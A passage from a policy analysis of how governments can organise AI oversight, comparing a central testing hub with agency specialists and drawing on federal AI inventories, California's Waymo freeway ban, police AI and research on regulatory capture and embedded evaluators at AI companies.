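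These are good reasons to hide the questions, the scores and perhaps the threshold, but not to hide how the government chooses trusted partners or who may look at a company's model. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework and that a select group of companies knows the final details. Smaller companies don't know whether the framework will affect them, and some have complained, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

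The Federation of American Scientists objects mainly that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. If the benchmark has a flaw, nobody outside the process has the expertise and access to notice. Its *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that the Defense Department bring in federally funded research centres as outside assessors. These centres, such as MITRE's national security centre, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, do research for the government under long-term agreements. They already have secure facilities and technical staff, and their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, would publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

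The proposal accepts that another assessor adds time and cost. Another weakness is that the research centres depend on the government instead. The Defense Department sponsors several of them and is also the NSA's parent, so an assessor might hesitate to tell the NSA that its benchmark is wrong. The proposal is still an improvement, because a second team of experts would at least see the classified test. It would work better if an agency that doesn't run the benchmark awarded and funded the assessors' contracts.

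### One large team or ten small ones

If Congress divided CAISI's $10 million equally among ten agencies, each would get $1 million, enough for four people at $250,000 each, with nothing left for computing. If every testing team needed three people to run its secure environment, update its tests and deal with developers, the ten agencies would have ten people left to study models, one in each agency. A single hub with the same 40 people would have 37. If the health department's one remaining expert were a virologist, nobody there could judge a model's hacking skills, and if she left, nobody could judge its knowledge of biology either.

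The illustration overstates the added cost for a few agencies. The Energy Department's national laboratories and the NSA already employ cleared scientists and run secure computers for other work, so testing models adds much less to their fixed costs. Four extra people at a nuclear weapons laboratory could probably do useful work within months, while at the Agriculture Department they would spend their first year building what the laboratory already has. Fixed costs are therefore a strong reason not to spread frontier testing across the whole government, but only a weak reason not to use the laboratories.

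The best argument against a single hub is that it has a single set of blind spots. If a hub misses one dangerous ability in five, an equally good, independent second team would miss one in five of those, so only one in 25 would get past both. But if the second team copies the first team's tests, it will miss mostly the same things. The computing limits described above are a likely example, because any team that used a standard limit would have underestimated the same models, and all of the teams could have agreed with one another.

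The similar verdicts on GLM-5.2 in London and Washington are a little less reassuring than they look, because the two centres probably have some habits in common. They agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share their research. Even good tests also leave a lot uncertain. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) notes that the British institute itself acknowledged in 2024 that evaluations couldn't give confident assurance that a system was safe.

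Subject knowledge is the other reason to involve more agencies. An American proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would have NIST, the energy laboratories and the defence, intelligence, national security and health agencies set hazard levels for AI together, with stronger safeguards at each level. It draws on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear hazards and the biosafety levels that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses for laboratories. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would have six months to publish them. (The proposal would also place independent examiners inside the companies.)

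Experts on dangerous pathogens are much more likely to work at a health agency or a weapons laboratory than at a standards institute, and may not want to move. The American order follows the same logic by giving cyber tests to the NSA, but it leaves biology and chemistry to CAISI and whoever else takes them up.

Defenders of a hub can reply that it could use the knowledge of agency specialists without employing them. A pathogen expert at the health department, for example, could write questions and grade answers for a test that the hub runs. This arrangement seems right for most of the work. The hub would keep the agreements, the secure environment and the computing, which are expensive for agencies to duplicate, and the agencies would judge which answers are dangerous. But the hub could still have blind spots, because it would choose how long each model gets to work and how hard the testers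 push it. The government therefore needs at least one other team with its own methods, such as a weapons laboratory or one of the research centres that the Federation of American Scientists suggests, to test some of the same models before seeing the hub's results.

### Auditors hired by the companies

Companies will soon pay for some outside checking themselves. Reuters (December 2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump in September. As late as November, the administration hadn't said how it would monitor the commitments, according to ABC News.

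The minimum standards for internal controls are due on January 31, 2027, a month after the companies have to hire their auditors, so the auditors will start without a common standard. An auditor of internal controls would normally check whether a company ran the tests it promised, who saw the results and whether a manager could overrule them. Government testers see a model for a few weeks at most, so they are badly placed to check any of that. But the auditors may never test a model unless the standards require it, and few private firms have the classified knowledge to judge whether a model could help somebody build a weapon. The auditors could help the government's testers most by showing them where a company tested too little, if their contracts allow it.

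## Who can audit AI systems in use

Agencies can share one test of a frontier model, but a deployment audit covers a single system, because the results depend on the people it affects and on what officials do with its output. The US Justice Department's PATTERN tool, for example, predicts which prisoners will reoffend, and Brookings links it to decisions about who is eligible for early release. An auditor would have to find the tool, classify its risk, get the data, test how it performs on prisoners, and check how staff review its scores and handle appeals. Someone would then have to order fixes for any problems.

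### Auditing a prison risk score

Finding the systems is difficult. Federal agencies list their uses of AI in an annual inventory. Brookings studied the inventories from 2023 to 2025, along with OMB memos, public comments, federal job adverts and 11 interviews with current and former federal employees. Agencies write their own entries, and some offices listed statistical programming languages such as R and Stata while others left them out. The Defense Department and some intelligence agencies don't have to report, no agency has to report national security or research uses, and the inventory doesn't cover AI that DOGE deployed.

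The agency's own specialist is better placed to find systems, because an insider is much more likely to hear that a colleague has started pasting case notes into a chatbot. A central team can find some of the systems the insider misses. GSA, for example, negotiates software prices for many agencies, so it should have a fair idea of which ones bought a tool they never listed.

The centre should have more say in classifying risk. PATTERN appears twice in the 2025 inventory, classed as high-impact by one office and not high-impact by another. Two agencies in the Department of Homeland Security also read the same rule differently. Immigration and Customs Enforcement classed a use as not high-impact if its output wasn't the "principal basis" for a decision, while Customs and Border Protection marked such uses as high-impact. According to Langevin, the department has its own framework for identifying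 high-risk systems, so the lack of a framework doesn't explain the difference. Specialists at each agency could apply that agency's reading correctly and still give similar tools different safeguards.

A central reviewer working from a form can't tell whether prison staff follow PATTERN's score almost every time or treat it as one fact among many. The agency should therefore propose the tool's classification, with evidence of how often staff depart from its output. A central office should settle disagreements and review every downgrade.

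Agencies have downgraded some AI uses, and auditors could review those decisions. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those that agencies had earlier labeled "rights-impacting" or "safety-impacting", 175 became high-impact and 32 did not. Nine of the 32 were law-enforcement uses at the Justice Department, and the downgraded uses included software that sorts threats for FBI field offices. For more than half of the 32, the agency said the output wasn't the principal basis for a decision. Eight other uses gained the high-impact label, including some in medical diagnosis and billing.

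A rule change may be part of the explanation. According to Brookings, agencies in 2024 had to report uses that "control or significantly influence" an outcome, although Langevin notes that the 2024 memo already used "principal basis" in its definition of rights-impacting AI. Threat-sorting software can determine which tip an agent reads first without being the principal basis for any arrest. The FBI's downgrade may therefore be correct under the 2025 rule and still leave an important system without the required tests.

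To test PATTERN, an auditor would need its scores, the information behind them and records of what prisoners did after their release. A Justice Department specialist can probably get these within the department, while a hub would have to negotiate for sensitive personal data one agency at a time. But a hub has the advantage with vendors. Contractors worked on 72 percent of the deployed systems with development information in the 2025 inventory, though most entries lack that information. One agency with one contract may struggle to make a vendor hand over its test results. A hub asking on behalf of 20 agencies has more leverage and only has to ask once.

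Testing needs people from both the hub and the agency. Suppose a benefits tool wrongly flags 4 percent of honest claims from English speakers and 8 percent of those from Spanish speakers. An auditor who checks 100 honest claims from each group would expect about four wrong flags in one and eight in the other, a gap that chance could easily produce. With 1,000 from each, the auditor would expect about 40 and 80, a gap that chance would almost never produce. A statistician at a hub would know how many claims to check and could reuse the method on the next agency's tool. But a caseworker who can read the files first has to establish which claims were honest.

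The agency's specialist is also the best person to check human review, because it depends on details of the job, such as whether a reviewer gets two minutes or 20 for each case. A useful test is to slip cases with known errors into the queue and count how many the reviewers catch. A hub could design the test, while the specialist writes errors that a caseworker might miss. A low number of appeals is weak evidence that the tool works well, because people who don't know that software helped decide their case have little reason to question the software, and the 2025 OMB memo dropped the requirement to tell the public about these systems in plain language.

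Only the agency can order a fix, because it runs the programme, and it can also decide to leave the problem unfixed. Its chief AI officer can waive a safeguard that would create "an unacceptable impediment" to critical operations, and Langevin found that agencies handle waiver requests differently. At GSA, a request goes to the chief AI officer and a board of senior leaders. At Homeland Security, the chief AI officer coordinates with the relevant officials, and the department re-evaluates each waiver every year. Neither agency's compliance plan disclosed whether it had granted any waivers. A central office can't run the prison system's software, but it could publish the waivers that agencies already have to report to OMB.

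### The missing risk information

The 2025 inventory lists 445 high-impact uses of AI. More than 85 percent of those already in operation lacked some of the required information on testing, impact assessment, monitoring or appeals. Brookings counted "in process" answers for these systems as missing.

The missing answers suggest that the centre didn't enforce its own rule more than they suggest that agencies can't check themselves, because anyone can see that a box on a form is empty. OMB publishes a combined list of the agencies' entries, so it could have sent the incomplete ones back. Small agencies with little money can't account for most of the blanks, because the 11 small agencies in the inventory listed only 60 uses between them, high-impact or not. Agencies with more than 15,000 employees listed 76 percent of the total. The problem also predates the current administration. Langevin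 cites a 2023 study that could verify fewer than 40 percent of the actions that earlier federal AI rules required.

OMB's memo gave agencies until April 2026 to document these safeguards, so some of the missing information may not have been due yet, although the systems were already in use.

The missing answers are weak evidence about whether agencies can audit, because an agency may have tested a system carefully and never recorded it, or filled in every box after a poor test. The two classifications of PATTERN are better evidence against leaving agencies to check themselves, since at least one office must have been wrong. The inventory is stronger evidence for a central office that can reject entries than for moving auditors out of the agencies. Rejecting incomplete entries would take a few careful readers with the authority to insist on an answer.

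### How many auditors, and where

Doing the audits would take many more people. As an illustration, if each of the 445 high-impact uses needed one audit a year and each audit took six person-weeks, the work would total 2,670 person-weeks a year. With 44 working weeks per auditor after leave and training, the government would need about 61 full-time auditors. Although that is a small number for the federal government, it is large compared with its recent AI recruitment. According to Brookings, the government advertised only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise from the start of 2025 to March 2026.

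The break-even rule for sharing specialists helps decide where the 61 should work, because that depends on how much audit work each agency has.

| High-impact uses in the agency | Audit work a year | Share of one auditor's year | Hiring is cheaper if an outsider takes more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 weeks | 14% | 7.3 times as long |
| 2 | 12 weeks | 27% | 3.7 times as long |
| 4 | 24 weeks | 55% | 1.8 times as long |
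| 7 | 42 weeks | 95% | 1.05 times as long |

An agency with eight or more high-impact uses has enough work to keep at least one auditor busy all year, so it gains little from sharing auditors with other agencies. The 41 agencies that reported average 11 high-impact uses, but five large agencies account for more than half of all uses in the inventory, and many small ones probably have one or two high-impact uses or none. Most auditors should therefore work inside the large agencies, and the small agencies should share the rest.

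A hub may make more sense for the narrow skills within an audit. Suppose one of the six weeks needs a specialist, such as someone who can test face recognition or speech software. An agency with 10 high-impact uses would need specialists for only 10 weeks a year, and probably several kinds. Across the government, this comes to 445 weeks of work, enough for about 10 specialists. They could work from a hub while 51 general auditors did the rest from inside the agencies. If the hub did everything and its staff took twice as long as insiders, it would need 121 people.

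Six weeks is a guess, and the number of audits could easily grow. Restoring the 32 downgraded uses would raise the total to 65 auditors. Nearly 60 percent of uses whose stage is known are still pilots or not yet deployed. An audit may also become outdated when a vendor replaces the model inside a product.

### California's freeway ban on Waymo

The federal inventory covers only the government's own AI. Sector regulators oversee private systems. In November 2026, for example, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) used its powers against Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company.

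The DMV had strengthened its rules that April. To get the permit required to test or deploy driverless cars, a company must now submit a safety case, a document that explains how the system works and gives evidence on at least 14 safety topics. According to the law firm Covington (2026), the DMV evaluates the safety case and may bring in outside technical help. Companies must also report collisions and system failures, and the DMV can demand information about risky behaviour by their cars. The department can limit where, how fast and in what weather a company's cars drive, and how many it runs (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026).

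Waymo's trouble with construction zones began in Phoenix, outside the DMV's jurisdiction, where its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones six times in April. On May 18, seven Waymo cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the company restricted freeway driving the next day. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which it had to file with NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, Waymo attributed the May incidents to software that failed to recognise the construction zones, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles, began updating their software on June 16 and began returning to freeways on June 25.

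The cars kept entering closed lanes. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that a later federal filing listed at least eight more incidents between October 1 and November 6. Three Waymos also entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, and another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On November 11 the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways, restricting both its deployment and driverless-testing permits (*DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways*, 2026).

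According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), the DMV called the repeated entries "an imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that they had continued despite restrictions and corrective action after the May incidents. Waymo can still carry passengers on city streets. Potter reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company then stopped its freeway rides in every state, although the order covered only California. On November 19 Waymo filed two more recalls, over closed freeway lanes and police hand signals. They covered 4,488 vehicles, the company's whole driverless fleet, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

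The DMV could act without examining the software. It knew where the cars had gone, it had seen the same mistake in May, and somebody had filmed the car on Interstate 280. Waymo says its cars have 82 percent fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers, and a regulator that looked only at that average might not have acted. But a motor-vehicle department can recognize, without help from an AI hub, that a mistake that is rare across all of Waymo's miles endangers the same small group each time, the crews who work in closed lanes.

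The regulators needed technical help more in June. The recall report describes the software update in Waymo's words and mentions no outside test of it. Either no outsider tested the update or the test missed the fault. A few engineers who could run the new software through hundreds of simulated construction zones might have prevented the autumn incidents. Waymo updated the software again on November 6. The DMV dated the Burlingame incident to November 5, but the federal filing put it a few days after the update, which would mean the second fix also failed.

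Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that Waymo must prove its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions before it can return to freeways. The California DMV must judge that proof, and its rules let it hire outsiders to assess it. A central hub with driving-software experts could do this assessment while the DMV kept control of the permit. When the DMV was writing the rules, some commenters worried that outside experts would see confidential information, and the DMV replied that contracts would protect it.

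Driverless cars are unusually easy for a sector regulator to oversee because they need a permit and their mistakes happen in public. An employer can screen job applications with AI without a permit, and rejected applicants may never find out that AI was used.

### Whether police forces can test general-purpose AI

Police use of general-purpose AI is much harder to oversee, because a mistake may be hidden in a case file. Relins and Birks, of the University of Leeds, argue that local forces can't evaluate these tools and that an independent national body should.

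One argument starts with how developers build older kinds of AI. To make face-matching software, a developer has to define a correct match, collect labelled examples and measure the errors, so the police force that buys it can ask for an error rate. But a force can set a general-purpose model to summarising witness statements just by writing a prompt, without anyone first deciding what a good summary is. A summary can mislead even if every sentence in it is true, because it can leave out an important fact. Bias is also harder to count when it lies in the wording, for example if a model describes one ethnic group as "aggressive" and another as "distressed" for the same behaviour.

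Relins and Birks think that the two usual safeguards, expert evaluation and human review, fail. Experts have no agreed criteria, established methods or past findings to draw on. An officer can verify a fluent summary only by going back to the original, which is the work the tool was supposed to save. The model's own explanation is little help, since it may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

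One proposal is to pause the operational use of general-purpose AI in policing until there is enough evidence about how it behaves in specific police tasks. A national body, independent of vendors, police and government, would gather that evidence and have the power to approve uses, attach conditions and suspend them. It would also need to retest after updates, because a finding about one version of a model may not hold for the next.

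Dozens of police forces can't each do original research on every new model. Human review is also a poor way to catch omissions, since an officer has to hear the whole interview to learn what a summary left out. It works better for invented details, which an officer can check by looking up the passages the summary relies on. This is quick if the tool marks them.

The claim that accuracy can't be measured goes too far. An auditor could take 200 recorded interviews, ask experienced detectives to list the facts that a summary of each must contain, and count the omissions and inventions in the tool's summaries and in summaries written by officers. Researchers have already counted false statements in AI-written medical notes, which are just as open-ended. Relins and Birks argue about what police forces can't know, but they didn't test any police tool, so their paper isn't evidence of how often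 the tools fail.

Two of their own points also weaken their case for centralising. If experts in evaluating these tools don't exist yet, a national body can't hire them either, although it could train them faster than separate forces could. They also say that findings from one operational setting generalise poorly to the next. If so, a national body couldn't clear a summarising tool for a rural force by testing it in a big city. It would need recordings, case outcomes and detectives' judgement from many forces, and each force would need somebody who could supply and interpret them. Even the pause would depend on local staff, because Relins and Birks note that much of the uptake comes from individual practitioners, and a national body is unlikely to notice when one officer starts using a chatbot.

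The strongest part of their case is that an outside body should be able to block a use of AI before it starts. California could wait for Waymo's mistakes because people saw them and could tell which company's car had made them. If an AI-written police summary leaves out a threat to a child, and a supervisor relies on it in deciding not to escalate the case, nobody may ever connect the decision with the software, so a regulator that waits for incidents would hear of very few.

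Britain has recently set up Police.AI, a national capability for AI in policing, but Relins and Birks say that no existing body combines all the features they want at the right scale. They acknowledge that if one body employs most of the experts, it may be the only one able to check its own work, so they want it to publish its methods and reasoning in enough detail for outsiders to challenge them. Specialists inside police forces would be well placed to do that, because they see the mistakes a tool makes after the national body has approved it.

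## Capture by the companies or agencies being overseen

A specialist inside a police force may notice that an approved tool makes mistakes but keep quiet because the chief constable has just paid for it. A specialist at a national body doesn't answer to the chief constable, but may keep quiet in the hope of a job at the company that made the tool. Both kinds of capture can happen without bribery, and captured officials can sincerely believe that their decisions were fair.

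There is little direct evidence about capture in AI oversight, because the overseers are new and publish little. The best studies of capture concern banks, patents and securities law, and some of their findings apply to AI oversight much better than others.

### Four routes to capture

The most familiar route to capture is the prospect of a later job with a company being overseen. An official who might want to work there has a reason not to annoy the company, even if nobody has made an offer. Greg Barbaccia returned to the software company Palantir after chairing the council of chief AI officers, but that doesn't show that he favoured it as chair. A government that ruled out such moves would struggle to hire people who know AI.

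Overseers also depend for information on the companies and agencies they oversee. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their most capable internal models and other private information. The companies had no veto over the report, but any of them could drop out silently until it had approved the use of its information. METR acknowledged that its need for good working relationships influenced this rule. It also left out some unflattering claims that were hard to defend and mattered little to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions, but a government hub that relies on voluntary access has the same reasons to avoid offending the companies it oversees.

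A shared outlook is harder to notice. People who trained together and have the same friends tend to worry about the same risks and overlook the same ones. METR has said that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, partly because accountants with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

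The fourth route to capture is loyalty to an employer, which can occur without any company's involvement. If a benefits agency asks its own data scientist to check its claims software, the managers who want the software to work also decide the data scientist's pay and next project.

| Route | Hub that tests frontier models | Specialist who checks their own agency's AI |
|---|---|---|
| Next job | Wide, because a few developers employ many of the people with the same skills | Narrower, though vendors also hire |
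| Dependence for information | Wide if developers can refuse access | Wide, because the agency holds the data |
| Shared outlook | With researchers at the developers | With the staff who run the programme |
| Loyalty to the employer | Depends on whether the hub's parent department also promotes the industry | Widest, because the employer owns the system |

The FTC's technologists and other specialists at regulators mostly avoid the conflict of loyalty, but they still need information from the companies they investigate and may want to work for those companies one day.

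A hub also gives companies a single target. Suppose each overseer has an independent 10 percent chance of being captured. With one hub, there is a 10 percent chance that oversight fails everywhere. With ten agencies that each oversee their own sector, the chance that at least one is captured rises to 65 percent (1 − 0.9¹⁰), but total failure is much less likely because all ten would have to be captured. On average, a tenth of the oversight fails under both designs.

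A second team that tests some of the same models would help catch problems a hub misses. It also guards against capture, though less well if staff on both teams hope to work for the same five companies.

### Banks that two supervisors took turns to rate

Bank supervision in the United States provides a rare test of whether overseers reach different judgments depending on which institution they work for. A bank with a state charter is supervised by its state's banking department and by a federal agency, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. Since the mid-1990s, the two supervisors have taken turns examining most of the healthier state banks, usually every 12 months, or every 18 for small banks. Each examination ends in a rating from 1 (the best) to 5, which affects what the bank pays for deposit insurance and whether it can merge with another bank.

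Federal and state supervisors take turns examining the same banks on a fixed schedule, so the tougher supervisor doesn't end up with the worse banks. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) uses this rotation to compare the ratings each gave from 1996 to 2010. Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors, who partly offset the downgrades by upgrading banks more often. The gap was widest in the rating of a bank's management, where supervisors probably have the most discretion. Banks also reported more bad loans and higher capital ratios under federal supervisors, which suggests that the tougher examiners made them admit and correct problems.

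Agarwal and colleagues thought it unlikely that state supervisors were being friendly to learn more from banks while their strict counterparts found the problems, because friendly partners wouldn't keep reversing the strict supervisors' downgrades. States with relatively lenient supervisors also had higher rates of bank failure. That comparison is weaker evidence than the rotation, since such states may differ in other ways, but a wide gap between the two supervisors' ratings also predicted severe distress at the individual bank. The rotation has since become a standard research tool. *Supervising Failing Banks* (2026) uses it to study how early strictness affected banks in the 2008 financial crisis.

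Agarwal and colleagues found that local unemployment best explained why state supervisors were more lenient than federal ones. The gap was widest when the local economy was weak, and state supervisors seem to have worried about the harm a crackdown would do to it. State supervisors also lacked money and skilled staff. The researchers found no support for the idea that state supervisors were lenient because they wanted jobs in banking.

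State and federal bank supervisors don't correspond neatly to embedded specialists and a hub, because both come from outside the bank. But the reasons for leniency apply quite well to an agency that checks its own AI. A benefits office with a long backlog values fast claims software much as a state values local lending, and it will probably be most reluctant to switch the software off when the backlog is worst. Its specialist is also likely to be short of staff. Discretion probably matters too, because an agency has plenty of it when deciding whether a tool is the "principal basis" for a decision. That is one reason for a central office to review downgrades.

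The same finding should worry people who want a national hub, since a national hub is local to its own country's companies. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American business, and most of the leading developers are American. Its staff might therefore be harder on a Chinese model than on an equally dangerous American one, even if nobody told them to be. Critics quoted by ABC News fear that closer ties to the White House could lead the centre to tone down its findings in deference to the technology industry. Nobody has tested whether the American centre goes easier on American models than the British institute does. The two could find out by scoring the same models separately on one scale before comparing results.

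Before the rotation began, many state banks had federal and state supervisors at the same time. Agarwal and colleagues found that supervision was noticeably more lenient when the two alternated than when the tougher one was always present. So if a hub and an agency audited the agency's AI in alternate years, the agency's verdicts could undo some of the hub's. It would be safer for the agency to audit every year and for the hub to recheck a sample that the agency doesn't choose.

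### Patent examiners and securities lawyers

Unlike the bank study, a study of patents found that the revolving door between government and industry does harm. Examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office decide whether an invention deserves a patent, and many later join law firms that file applications for inventors. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) covers more than 10,000 examiners and over a million applications. About 1,000 of the examiners left for law firms, according to Boult, a British firm of patent attorneys.

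Patent examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them. Two other results count against the innocent explanation that an examiner comes to know a firm, likes its careful applications and eventually goes to work there. Examiners were also more lenient towards other firms near the one that hired them, where they might have wanted to work. The patents they granted in these cases were broader but received fewer citations from later patents, which suggests that the inventions were worse. The effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring examiners and weakened in recessions.

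deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, reached a different result for lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. They collected the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. If lawyers wanted to please future employers, those who later joined private firms should have been softer. On the whole, the evidence fitted the opposite idea, that lawyers get good private jobs by showing how well they can enforce the law. Treasury & Risk (2012) reported from an early version that lawyers who went on to defend clients against the SEC had been more likely to refer cases to the Justice Department or to name chief executives as defendants.

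The securities data also showed some signs of favour-seeking. The study covered only cases that reached court, so it would have missed any investigation that a lawyer quietly dropped. An investigator at the Project on Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, told The New York Times that the group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before cases reached court. *Revolving Elites* (Cox and Thomas, 2019) reviews the research on whether the SEC's revolving door has weakened its enforcement and calls that research inconclusive.

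The patent and securities studies may differ partly because the new employers want different things. A law firm that files patent applications gains directly when an examiner grants them. A firm that defends companies against the SEC sells its knowledge of how tough cases work, so a record of tough enforcement makes an SEC lawyer more attractive to hire.

AI testers fall somewhere between the two. Developers employ people to find dangerous behaviour in their own models, so a government tester who finds a flaw others missed has shown a skill developers want to hire. But the developer gains nothing when the same tester recommends delaying a release or publishes an embarrassing result. If so, the prospect of a job in industry would make testers better at finding flaws but more timid about publishing them or recommending delays. This is only an inference from two other professions, but it suggests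 watching how a hub reports and follows up its findings at least as closely as how many it makes.

### Resident examiners at banks and nuclear plants

Resident examiners are government overseers who work full time inside the companies they oversee. They are the nearest well-documented parallel to embedded specialists, though unlike embedded specialists, they don't work for the organisation they check. They see far more than a visitor would, but they also spend every day with the people they oversee.

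After the 2008 crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises several of the largest American banks, asked why it had missed so much. David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, led the review in 2009 and interviewed the New York Fed's staff. His report described supervisors who deferred too much to the banks, were afraid to speak up, and watered down their findings to reach agreement with colleagues. Many of them thought a friendly style would get them more information, which is the dependence METR described, even though they had a legal right to that information.

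The review is limited as evidence. Its interviewees were explaining a disaster they had just lived through, and nobody compared resident examiners with equally skilled ones who stayed in the office. The interviews also point to the supervisors' own managers as much as to the banks. Supervisors who feared speaking up were partly afraid of their bosses, and moving them back to headquarters wouldn't have changed that.

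The Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepts the risk of capture that comes with stationing resident inspectors at each American nuclear power plant. To limit that risk, its policy is to move them after seven years at most. Inspectors need time to learn a plant, which is a reason not to move them every year. If a newcomer takes six months to become useful, learning takes up a quarter of a two-year posting but only about 7 percent of a seven-year one.

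Many government AI specialists have appointments of two to four years, so a seven-year limit would rarely apply to them. A tester would also need to move sooner, because a frontier developer can replace its models several times a year, and knowledge of an old model loses value much faster than knowledge of a reactor.

### Six evaluators inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited bank supervisors as a precedent for giving outside evaluators permanent access to AI companies. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR staff received company equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can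 require some redactions. The company said evaluators should hold no equity in it and shouldn't depend on it financially or operationally.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under an earlier, stricter agreement that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

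The first assessment under the new terms came out on November 5. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said it did so to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR was allowed to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

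Anthropic cut nothing when it had a veto and a great deal when it had none, probably because Jurkovic and colleagues had read only its internal risk report, while the later team had seen much more. Deeper access gives evaluators a better basis for their conclusions but makes it harder for outsiders to check them. Readers then have to take more on trust, so it matters more whether the evaluators are captured.

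There is some evidence that they aren't. On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's models as of July 15 had posed a low risk of catastrophe, but judged that they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The reviewers published this substantive disagreement even though they need the company's goodwill to keep working there. But it is a single, fairly mild case from the first weeks of the arrangement, whereas the New York Fed's trouble came from years of daily contact.

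OpenAI signed agreements in November with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Under Apollo's terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), six people will work inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

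These terms are quite good for documents but weak for conversations. An employee who says that managers ignored a warning is probably the most valuable source an assessor can have, and often no document backs up the story. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but thought they fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised. He also cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal speaks well of Goodfire, but owners who could sell their firm to a company it assesses have a conflict of interest like that of officials who could later work for a company they oversee.

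A company can't ask bank supervisors or nuclear inspectors to leave, as it can with all these evaluators. Gyges, writing before Anthropic announced the detailed terms, objected that METR had no authority that the company couldn't revoke. This is a fair description of what METR lacks, but it is a poor reason to refuse the access, because the evaluators learn things that no government team now knows. A government that wanted its own resident examiners could give them the same desks and laptops, along with a legal right to stay.

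Six American companies have until December 2026 to hire outside auditors, which raises the question of who pays. Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, proposed a market in which governments set the safety outcomes, license private regulators and require AI companies to buy regulation from one of them. They expected competition to make these regulators more inventive than public agencies, but recognised that it could also lead to capture. Their warnings included the credit rating agencies before the 2008 crisis and the oversight of the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed, in 2018 and 2019. Companies that choose their own regulator may shop for an easy one. Clark and Hadfield saw more hopeful precedents in private certification of medical devices and in British legal services, and proposed that the government police the private regulators. That requires government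 staff who can tell a careful audit from a soft one, so hiring auditors reduces the need for public expertise but doesn't remove it.

### Inspectors general

An agency that checks its own AI can't remove its specialists' conflict of loyalty by asking them to be brave. The United States has long used inspectors general to address this kind of conflict. They are the internal watchdogs whose work on 18F, Login.gov and the VA's chat tools is discussed earlier. Congress created most of the system in the Inspector General Act of 1978.

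The design separates inspectors general from the managers they oversee. At the largest agencies, the president appoints the inspector general and the Senate confirms the choice, so the agency's head can neither pick nor dismiss the person who investigates them. The head has general supervision of the inspector general but, with narrow exceptions, can't stop an audit or an investigation. The inspector general reports to Congress twice a year, and when one reports an especially serious problem to the agency's head, the head has seven days to pass the report on to Congress. The separation is weaker at smaller agencies, where the agency's own leadership appoints the inspector general.

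Inspectors general are independent of the managers they oversee, but they can only recommend changes, which managers may reject. This limit is probably why the design has lasted, because an official who could shut down programmes would soon have to defend those decisions and could no longer judge them neutrally. The design protects inspectors general from their agencies much better than from the president, who can dismiss them.

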